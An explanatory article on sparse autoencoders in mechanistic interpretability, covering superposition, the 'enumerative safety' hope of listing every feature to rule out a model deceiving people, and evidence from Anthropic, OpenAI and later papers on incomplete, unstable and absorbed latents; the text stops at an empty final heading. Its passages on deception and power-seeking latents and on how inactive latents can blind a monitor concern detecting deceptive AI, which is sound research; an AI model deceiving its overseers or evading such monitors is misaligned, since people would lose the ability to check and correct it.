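# Sparse autoencoder tools and the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks

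## Full reverse-engineering, enumerative safety and the sparse autoencoder

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how the network produces its outputs. Nobody writes a network's behaviour by hand, so researchers try to reverse-engineer it, much as someone without a program's source code can take apart the compiled version to recover what it does. The most ambitious goal is to list everything a model represents, check the list, and conclude that the model will not deceive or manipulate people. The main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that splits a model's internal state into separate and often recognisable parts. Work on sparse autoencoders has since led to public collections of them, to companies, and to inspections of commercial models before release.

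### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights (numbers set during training), and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model repeats this for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The list that one layer computes for one token is an *activation*. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the lists passed between layers each hold 512 numbers, so each of these activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of the 512 numbers.

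A *neuron* is a single position in the list, at least in layers that treat each position separately. Many layers do this by applying a function to each number, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. That step gives the positions a special status, so it makes sense to ask what neuron 37 responds to. The residual stream, the running total that the layers of a transformer (the standard design for language models) all read from and add to, has no such step. An engineer could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes, so there is little reason to expect position 37 of the residual stream to mean anything.

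A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a photograph or a person's surname in a sentence. The working assumption in this literature is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, June 2022) explains why a reverse engineer needs features. The weights are like a compiled program and the activations are like its variables, and understanding the code requires knowing what the variables hold. The volume of an activation space also grows exponentially with its dimensions, so nobody can survey it point by point. If the space splits into N independent features, a person has N things to understand.

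### Features and circuits in an image classifier

The programme took its shape from *Zoom In*, a March 2020 essay about the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), all then at OpenAI, wrote it after spending thousands of hours looking at individual neurons. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into *circuits*, groups of features that together carry out a computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They compared these with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept.

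Their best evidence concerned a family of neurons that detect curves. They generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated the neurons most, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped firing and a neighbouring one started. They then studied the circuits around the neurons. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, found that later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors, and set all the weights by hand to make detectors that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that the neurons might also fire for some rare second kind of input, and that they did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

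That is a great deal of work for one family of neurons, but its claims could be proved wrong, which was often not true of interpretability research. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. However, a statement about a circuit of a dozen features covers very little of what a model does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits.

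They called their evidence for the claim about different models anecdotal. It consisted of a few low-level detectors, such as those for curves, that had turned up in several image networks. Circuits research could continue even if the claim were false, but researchers would have to make a catalogue from scratch for each important model, and make new ones for as long as developers kept changing the model.

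### Superposition

The same essay described the obstacle that has occupied the field ever since. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

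A circuit for cars in InceptionV1 shows how a network gets into this state. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this *superposition*, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so a later layer can still distinguish them, and the network saves neurons. Superposition is possible because, although a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

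Whether a network would learn such an arrangement by itself was an open question until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mostly working at the AI company Anthropic, built a case where they knew the features in advance. They generated artificial inputs x with n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network then had to squeeze the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and recover them:

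h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, and the training loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always active, the network kept the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. With sparser features, it began to store extra ones, at first as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and then in more elaborate shapes. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features, even when the features were sparse.

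When two features share space, the presence of one looks like a faint presence of the other, an effect called interference. Sparsity means the two are rarely active at once. The ReLU and a negative b set faint readings to zero, which removes much of the interference. In another test, with 100 features and 40 neurons, networks learned to compute the absolute values of features stored this way, so superposition can affect computation as well as storage.

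*Toy Models of Superposition* studies tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and it says that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. It argues that real networks fit its predictions. Some neurons have one meaning while others in the same layer have several, and in InceptionV1 polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are rarer. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one, and most of the later tools assume it.

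It also affects how long a complete list of features would be. Using a bound from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements), the same paper estimated that the maximum number of features a layer can hold grows in proportion to m / [(1−S)·log(1/(1−S))], where m is the layer's width and S is the fraction of tokens on which a feature is absent. For a fixed S, the maximum grows only in proportion to width, which is encouraging for enumeration. But it rises steeply as features become rarer, increasing six- to sevenfold when they appear on 1 token in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. Very rare features presumably exist in large numbers, since language models know about people whom the training text hardly mentions.

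### Enumeration as a safety argument

Late in *Toy Models of Superposition* comes a discussion of strategy, and it holds the clearest early statement of why anyone would want all the features of a model. The problem it starts from is that no one knows how to show that a model will *never* do something such as deliberately deceive. Tests can only sample behaviour. The argument runs roughly like this:

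1. What a network does follows from its features and the weights that connect them.
2. Suppose that researchers have a method that finds every feature, with none left over.
3. They can then make statements that begin "for every feature in this model". Logicians call this a universal quantifier. Someone with a partial list can only say "for every feature we happened to look at".
4. Such statements make it possible to rule out kinds of circuit, and so kinds of behaviour.
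5. Because the list covers the whole network, it also covers dangers that nobody thought to search for, the "unknown unknowns".

Most of the argument depends on the second step, which superposition makes difficult. If each neuron had one meaning, listing the features would be as easy as listing the neurons, but with superposition it is not even clear how many features there are. "Toy Models of Superposition" treats listing the features as equivalent to unfolding an activation into that of a larger imaginary network whose features don't overlap. Someone who knows every feature direction can, with high probability, do the unfolding, and someone who can do the unfolding has the list. The paper therefore calls any method that does either a "solution to superposition".

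A capable model needs to represent bad behaviour, so the fourth step cannot rest on showing that the model has no deception feature. A model that can follow the plot of a novel about a swindler, for example, must have some way of representing swindling. A footnote in the paper makes this point and gives an example of a subtler claim that would help: "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". Besides a list of features, researchers would need to know which circuits matter, such as those that compose an answer to a user, and to trace every path into them. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of features. Researchers would also have to watch for harmful conduct that the model assembles out of features that each look harmless alone.

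Another requirement in the same discussion is that explanations used to support statements about safety hold across all the inputs a model normally sees, and beyond them. Explanations that work for a narrow range of inputs are easier to get, since the features that appear together there often lie at right angles.

The name *enumerative safety* does not appear in that discussion. An early use, though perhaps not the first, is at the end of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023). The paper describes it as an ambitious dream, in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviours such as deception, and credits the idea to *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hope lasted longer than the phrase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that a way of looking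 inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and to establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Like enumerative safety, blocking all jailbreaks means covering every case. He noted that people currently discover a jailbreak only by stumbling on one that works.

### Three routes out of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes three ways to list a model's features. Developers could train models without superposition. Researchers could find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training. Or they could combine the two, changing the model enough to make the later analysis easier.

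Toy models can easily be trained without superposition by penalising the size of their activations, but performance suffers, since superposition seems to let a network behave like a much larger one. The same group had already met this problem in its work on softmax linear units, where it replaced a transformer's activation function with one that favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models. On its own, the change reduced performance as much as making the model 30 to 50% smaller. An added normalisation step restored the performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposed features through at low strength, where they were harder to detect than before.

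Finding feature directions after training leaves the model and its performance unchanged, but *Toy Models of Superposition* describes several difficulties with this approach. Nobody knows how many features to look for. The features do not line up with the parts of the network that do the computing, so a description in terms of features must still be connected to the network's computation. The calculation is also enormous, since researchers might have to factor a table of activations with millions of columns and billions of rows into a set of directions a thousand or more times larger than the layer. And training has already fixed how much the features overlap, without any pressure to reduce it.

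Most of the field took this route. The mathematics already existed as *sparse coding* or *dictionary learning*, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s to study vision. Soon after the superposition result, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the company Conjecture, tried this method on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, showed that a very simple kind of network could recover those features, contrary to some initial expectations.

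### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate stage. In a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, this stage is usually wider than the input, and training pushes all but a few of its units to zero for each input. Each unit is called a *latent*, and the latents and their directions together form a *dictionary*. A latent may not match a feature that the model actually uses.

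Cunningham and colleagues used a version with two equations. For an activation x,

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The first line is the encoder. The matrix M has one row for each latent. To get a latent's value in c, the encoder measures how far the activation points along that latent's row, adds an adjustable number from b, and sets negative results to zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction f (the same row of M) by the latent's value and adds the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Using the same directions for detecting and rebuilding is called *tied weights*. Most later designs have separate encoder and decoder matrices and an extra constant in the decoder. Cunningham and colleagues found that separate matrices left more latents in use when they worked on a transformer's neuron layers instead of its residual stream. A related design,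 the transcoder, is trained to reproduce what a layer computes, whereas an SAE only rebuilds an activation.

Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small, averaged over millions of activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent values multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses. Every direction must have length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

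Without the sparsity penalty, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining them. If each activation is a list of 512 numbers, a dictionary of 1,024 latents could have two for each position in the list, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would simply copy the original numbers, with about 512 latents active on every token. The penalty raises the loss for such a solution and favours one in which a handful of latents account for each activation.

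What a low loss shows about a model depends on the assumptions behind SAEs. According to *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), SAEs assume that networks compute a variety of features, that each feature is a single direction, that a network represents several features by adding their directions, and that only a small share of features are active at once. If one of these assumptions is false for some part of a model, an SAE will still return a dictionary, and the dictionary may still look tidy. A member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, questioned this picture in a post titled *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

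The definition of a feature is also less settled than it appears from the equations. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to give a satisfactory one and worked with the idea that a feature is whatever would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They also warned against settling on a definition too early. This is sensible advice for young research but awkward for a safety argument that depends on having *every* feature, because without a fixed definition it is unclear when the list of features is complete.

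Researchers have kept using SAEs despite this. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (June 2026) presents them as a practical response to superposition, in much the same terms as the 2023 papers.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how an SAE succeeds and how it fails. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors d1, d2 and d3 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two of them (the amount that one points along the other) is −½. The SAE has tied weights, no bias, a ReLU and a perfect dictionary, which consists of exactly these three directions.

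Suppose the first feature is present with strength 2, so the activation is 2·d1. The encoder computes 2 along d1, −1 along d2 and −1 along d3. The two negative values are interference between the directions, and the ReLU sets them to zero, leaving latents of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 2·d1, so the error is zero.

If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is d1 + d2. Along d1 the encoder computes 1 − ½ = ½, because the second feature lowers the value. It also computes ½ along d2, and −1 along d3, which becomes 0. The latents are therefore ½, ½ and 0, and the decoder returns ½·d1 + ½·d2, which is half of the true activation. The error is the other half, and since d1 + d2 has length one, the squared error is 0.25.

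The dictionary contains the right answer, latents of 1, 1 and 0, and a slower method that searched for the sparsest exact combination would find it. The encoder misses it because it reads each latent in a single step. To get latent 1 right in both cases it would have to correct differently depending on which *other* feature is present, and one ReLU cannot do that. (With all three features present at strength 1 there is no right answer to recover. The directions add up to zero, and the model itself can no longer tell the three features from none.)

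How much damage this does depends on sparsity. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any active feature has more than one, and the SAE is nearly always right. If each appears on half of all tokens, two or three are active together half the time, and the latents are wrong on every one of those tokens. An SAE depends on features rarely being active together, which is the same condition that makes superposition worthwhile for the network.

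### Variance explained, probes and steering

The most common score for an SAE is *variance explained*, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers, from 0 to 1. In the example with features on half of all tokens, it is 0.875 even though the latents are wrong on half of the tokens. When features are on 1% of tokens, it is 0.9975. The score measures how close the reconstruction is to the activation, so a high value does not establish that the latents correspond to the right features.

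A reconstruction can be close to the original activations and still change the model's behaviour. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The SAE had therefore left out something the model uses, which is a serious problem for a method meant to list everything. When they varied α, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations, though they said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

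A *linear probe* is an alternative to an SAE that takes fewer resources. A researcher collects examples with and without some known property, say true and false statements, and trains a simple classifier on the activations. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples and finds only properties that someone chose to look for. An SAE could in principle find properties that nobody had in mind. Superposition can affect probes too, since the direction for one property may overlap with those of unrelated ones.

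*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction can come from an SAE, a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. Steering can be used to control a model and to check interpretations of latents. If a latent seems to represent French but adding its direction doesn't affect the model's French, then probably either the label is wrong or the model doesn't use what the latent detects.

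### What "fully understood" would require

According to these founding texts, researchers fully understand a network only when five conditions hold. First, the list of features is complete, which in practice means that the reconstruction error is zero or that someone has examined the remainder and shown that it contains nothing important. Second, each description is right for weak and rare activations as well as the strongest ones, which seven kinds of test did not fully establish even for the curve detectors. Third, the account includes the connections, so that researchers can predict what will change when they edit weights. Fourth, it holds for inputs unlike any the researchers tried, because those are the inputs on which a hidden danger would matter. Fifth, the safety claim specifies a behaviour and the circuits that could produce it, and researchers have shown that the relevant features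 play no part in those circuits.

That is a very high bar, and a poor way to judge a tool built for a smaller job. A dictionary with large gaps can still be worth the effort if it leads an auditor to something that a linear probe, or a few well-chosen questions to the model, would have missed. But such gaps rule out claims about every feature in the model, and making those claims was the original reason for wanting the list.

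## The first dictionaries and the attempt to list every feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) traces the vision research behind the sparse autoencoder to a 1990s paper in which Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as sums of a few items from a learned dictionary. Olshausen and Field treated biological neurons as the dictionary items. Interpretability researchers instead treat a network's neurons as the data to explain and the dictionary items as the features they hope to find.

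Researchers applied the method to language before anyone proposed listing all of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, identifies a precedent in a 2018 method for giving sentences sparse, readable representations. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers, but their dictionary had no more directions than the activations had dimensions, so it could not hold every feature of a layer in superposition. A year later, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a reason to try a larger dictionary, which, if complete, would list what the layer represents.

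Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then tried larger dictionaries on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered almost all the features, even with a dictionary up to eight times the true size. Nobody knows the true size for a real model, so they looked for signs that would reveal it. One sign was agreement between dictionaries trained from different random starting values. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries of the right size should contain the same directions.

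On a small six-layer language model, the signs were too faint to interpret, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The group also worried that, if there were as many features as there seemed to be from its data, extracting them from the biggest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later suspected that the group had undertrained its language-model autoencoders. He also regretted publishing an estimate of the number of features (over 100,000 in a model whose activations held 256 numbers), because readers made too much of it.

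Other researchers replicated the toy result in 2023, with public code in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, and two groups applied the method to language models in parallel. Sharkey supervised one group, Cunningham and colleagues, who hoped that a scalable method that needed no labels would make models more transparent and easier to steer. The other group worked at Anthropic.

### 4,096 latents in a one-layer model

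In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They decomposed its MLP, the part that contains its 512 neurons, by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. They examined a dictionary with 4,096 latents most closely.

They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up because the neurons still had several meanings. They explained why with a small example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four possible inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for the first input only, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for the first two inputs, the model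 always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.

*Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder instead of stronger dictionary-learning methods, partly because it could handle billions of examples. The researchers also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to recover features.

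To test whether the latents made sense, the researchers divided the activation range of each latent and neuron into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. They did not rely on the texts that caused the strongest activations, because a neuron with several meanings can look as if it has only one at the top of its range. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, then scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons blind. His scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation and how well the examples fitted it, and anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron stood for.

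A larger-scale test showed a smaller gap between latents and neurons. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each latent and neuron, then used it to judge which tokens that latent or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Bricken and colleagues gathered their most detailed evidence on a few latents, which they had selected because they were easy to test. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 25% at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matched the latent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also trained a second transformer from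 a different random start and found a latent in it whose activity correlated with the Arabic latent's at 0.91.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a second dictionary on the result. Many of this dictionary's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for the others. They concluded that the original dictionary reflected something the model had learned, beyond patterns in the text.

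It was harder to judge how much of the layer the dictionary covered. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were *dead*, meaning they never became active in 100 million examples, and another 292 almost never did. When the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With the dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading such percentages as progress towards a full account, because they expected the remainder to be spread over a long tail of rarer features, so each further gain would need more and more latents.

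### Feature splitting

The larger dictionaries also divided features that the smaller ones had represented with a single latent, a pattern Bricken and colleagues called *feature splitting*. They followed it furthest for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The three looked like a fault at first, but one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the last to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. The split reflected a distinction that nobody had thought of.

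*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that a model has an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary represents the same set more coarsely. If so, choosing exactly the right number of latents matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary can summarise a large model. That is a reasonable defence for someone exploring a model, but it is less help to anyone who wants a complete list. The number of entries depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and a coarse entry may hide a distinction that matters for safety.

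### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

One-layer models are much simpler than the models people use, and a common worry was that the method would fail on large ones. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle of the model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

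The share of dead latents, meaning those that never activated on 10 million tokens, rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million worked.

Many latents were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One was active on many kinds of bugs in code, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another had its strongest activations almost entirely on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and weaker ones on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionary only on text.

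They then held this latent at ten times its highest recorded value while the model answered questions, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the latent using only texts on which it was active but tested it on prompts where it was not, so the result is good evidence that this direction affects the model's output in the way the label suggests. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because ten times the maximum is outside the range the model reached in their data. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a successful edit supports a claim about the edit, and that explaining the unedited computation takes further evidence.

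The dictionaries also contained latents for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues cautioned readers against inferring much from the existence of these latents, since a model can represent lying without lying. They thought it more useful to find out when the latents become active.

### The London boroughs

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested how complete its dictionaries were. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming one member of a family, such as a particular physicist, and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary with 34 million latents covered only about 60% of the boroughs.

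Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary has a 50% chance of including a concept that appears slightly less than once in N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents, roughly 80 times as many as their largest one had. Training data would have to grow in proportion if an autoencoder needs to see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it.

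A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. If a model's features combine in this way, the list of features can be much shorter than the number of concepts, but a safety check would also have to cover combinations of features.

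They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They had no estimate of the total, no way of knowing when they had reached it, and some doubt about whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the question. With their methods, finding the features of every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had, as Sharkey's group had feared. They had covered one layer, and they suspected that models spread many features over several layers, which a dictionary for one layer cannot fully untangle.

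The sparsity penalty also makes latents too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. A commenter on Sharkey's later review of his group's report illustrated this with one latent that has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the latent's value x, or (2 − x)² + x, it is smallest at x = 1.5, so even the best possible autoencoder under this loss gives a value 25% too low.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also scaled the method to a large model, training sparse autoencoders on the activations of GPT-4. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could also examine large dictionaries.

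### Latents that go silent

A complete list of features is useful for safety only if its entries can be trusted, including when they are inactive. David Chanin and colleagues described a failure they called *feature absorption*, in which a general latent does not activate on some cases it should cover because a more specialised latent activates instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a layer has one direction g for Arabic script and another direction s for a particular Arabic prefix, each of length one and at right angles to the other. A token with the prefix has the activation g + s. A dictionary with one latent for g and one for s gives both the value 1, so the penalty adds up to 2. Now replace the latent for s with one that points halfway between g and s. On the prefix, this latent alone reconstructs the activation exactly with a value of √2, or about 1.41, and the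 latent for Arabic script can stay at zero. Nothing changes on other Arabic tokens. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. An encoder with its own weights can keep the script latent at zero on the prefix by subtracting the reading along s from the reading along g.

Bricken and colleagues had seen something very similar before the term existed. Among the random examples they checked, their Arabic latent failed to activate on five instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script was active on those five. Someone watching only the main latent would have concluded that those tokens were not Arabic.

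When other latents fill the gaps, a monitor could watch the whole group, provided someone already knows which latents belong to it. This is easy to check for Arabic from the characters in the text, but no such independent check exists for deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that, with either splitting or absorption, an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent.

### Different runs, different latents

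In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested the expectation that dictionaries of the right size would contain the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they reported that changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights, was enough to produce different features.

There are two possible explanations when dictionaries trained from different starting weights contain different features. The dictionaries may be too small, so that each run captures a different part of a long list. Combining many runs would then bring researchers closer to a complete list, though this would take a lot of computation. Or there may be no single correct way to split up the activations, in which case some entries are products of the starting weights and there is no particular list to complete.

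Bricken and colleagues found close matches between latents from two separate transformers, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 for Arabic, Hebrew, base64 and DNA sequences. This is evidence that some latents recur. But these latents were chosen because they respond to distinctive kinds of text that simple rules can identify, so they are weak evidence about the typical latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that a latent that recurs across runs may still have the wrong description.

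### Dictionaries for random networks

Sparse autoencoders can also be tested on networks that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights. The usual quality scores were broadly similar to those for trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. This seems to conflict with the control in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and could interpret only the latents that responded to a single token. Bricken and colleagues read the latents themselves, whereas Heap and colleagues compared scores, including some from an automated process in which a language model describes latents. Both results can be right if the scores miss differences that a careful reader would notice.

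In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder itself, and also tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. To make this data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. This gave 32 features per dimension, much closer to actual practice than the two in Sharkey's experiment. They set the dictionary size and the number of active latents to the true values, which no one could do with a real model.

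Besides TopK, they tried BatchTopK, which shares the limit on active latents across a batch of inputs; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical). When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent.

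One weakness of the experiment is that its features appear independently of one another, unlike those of a language model, though Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. Another is that it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a much higher proportion than the roughly 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions in their tests on a real model, and crowding makes features harder to separate. TopK's near-perfect score shows that this simpler version of the problem could be solved, but its advantage did not carry over to real activations. The advantage is not stable on artificial data either. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents kept per input rose from 20 to 50.

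### Random baselines on a real model

For the real model, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on activations from 500 million tokens. They compared normal autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

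The table gives their results for the BatchTopK design. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent to detect a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
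|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model described 200 latents from each autoencoder and then tested each description on fresh text to measure how interpretable the latents were. Fully trained latents scored 0.90, and those kept near their random starting values scored 0.88.

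These figures seriously undermine the use of such scores as proof that a dictionary contains a model's real features, but they are not evidence that trained and random dictionaries perform equally well. Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but the comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Over repeated runs at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

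The strongest baseline can also learn more than its description suggests. Its latents must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions, but a latent at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to its start. That is far more similar than two random directions would typically be in 2,304 dimensions, so the latents could have moved a long way towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3. Variance explained dropped to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores fell less than one would expect if they depended on learning the right directions.

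A defender of sparse autoencoders can also argue that testing latents one at a time is unfair because they work in groups. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the classifier five latents, and the fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only about 3 to 8%. Korznikov and colleagues also pointed out that researchers label and steer latents individually, which makes sense only if individual latents mean something. They concluded that the usual evaluations are inadequate, but said they were not rejecting sparse autoencoders as an approach.

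### How far the lists have got

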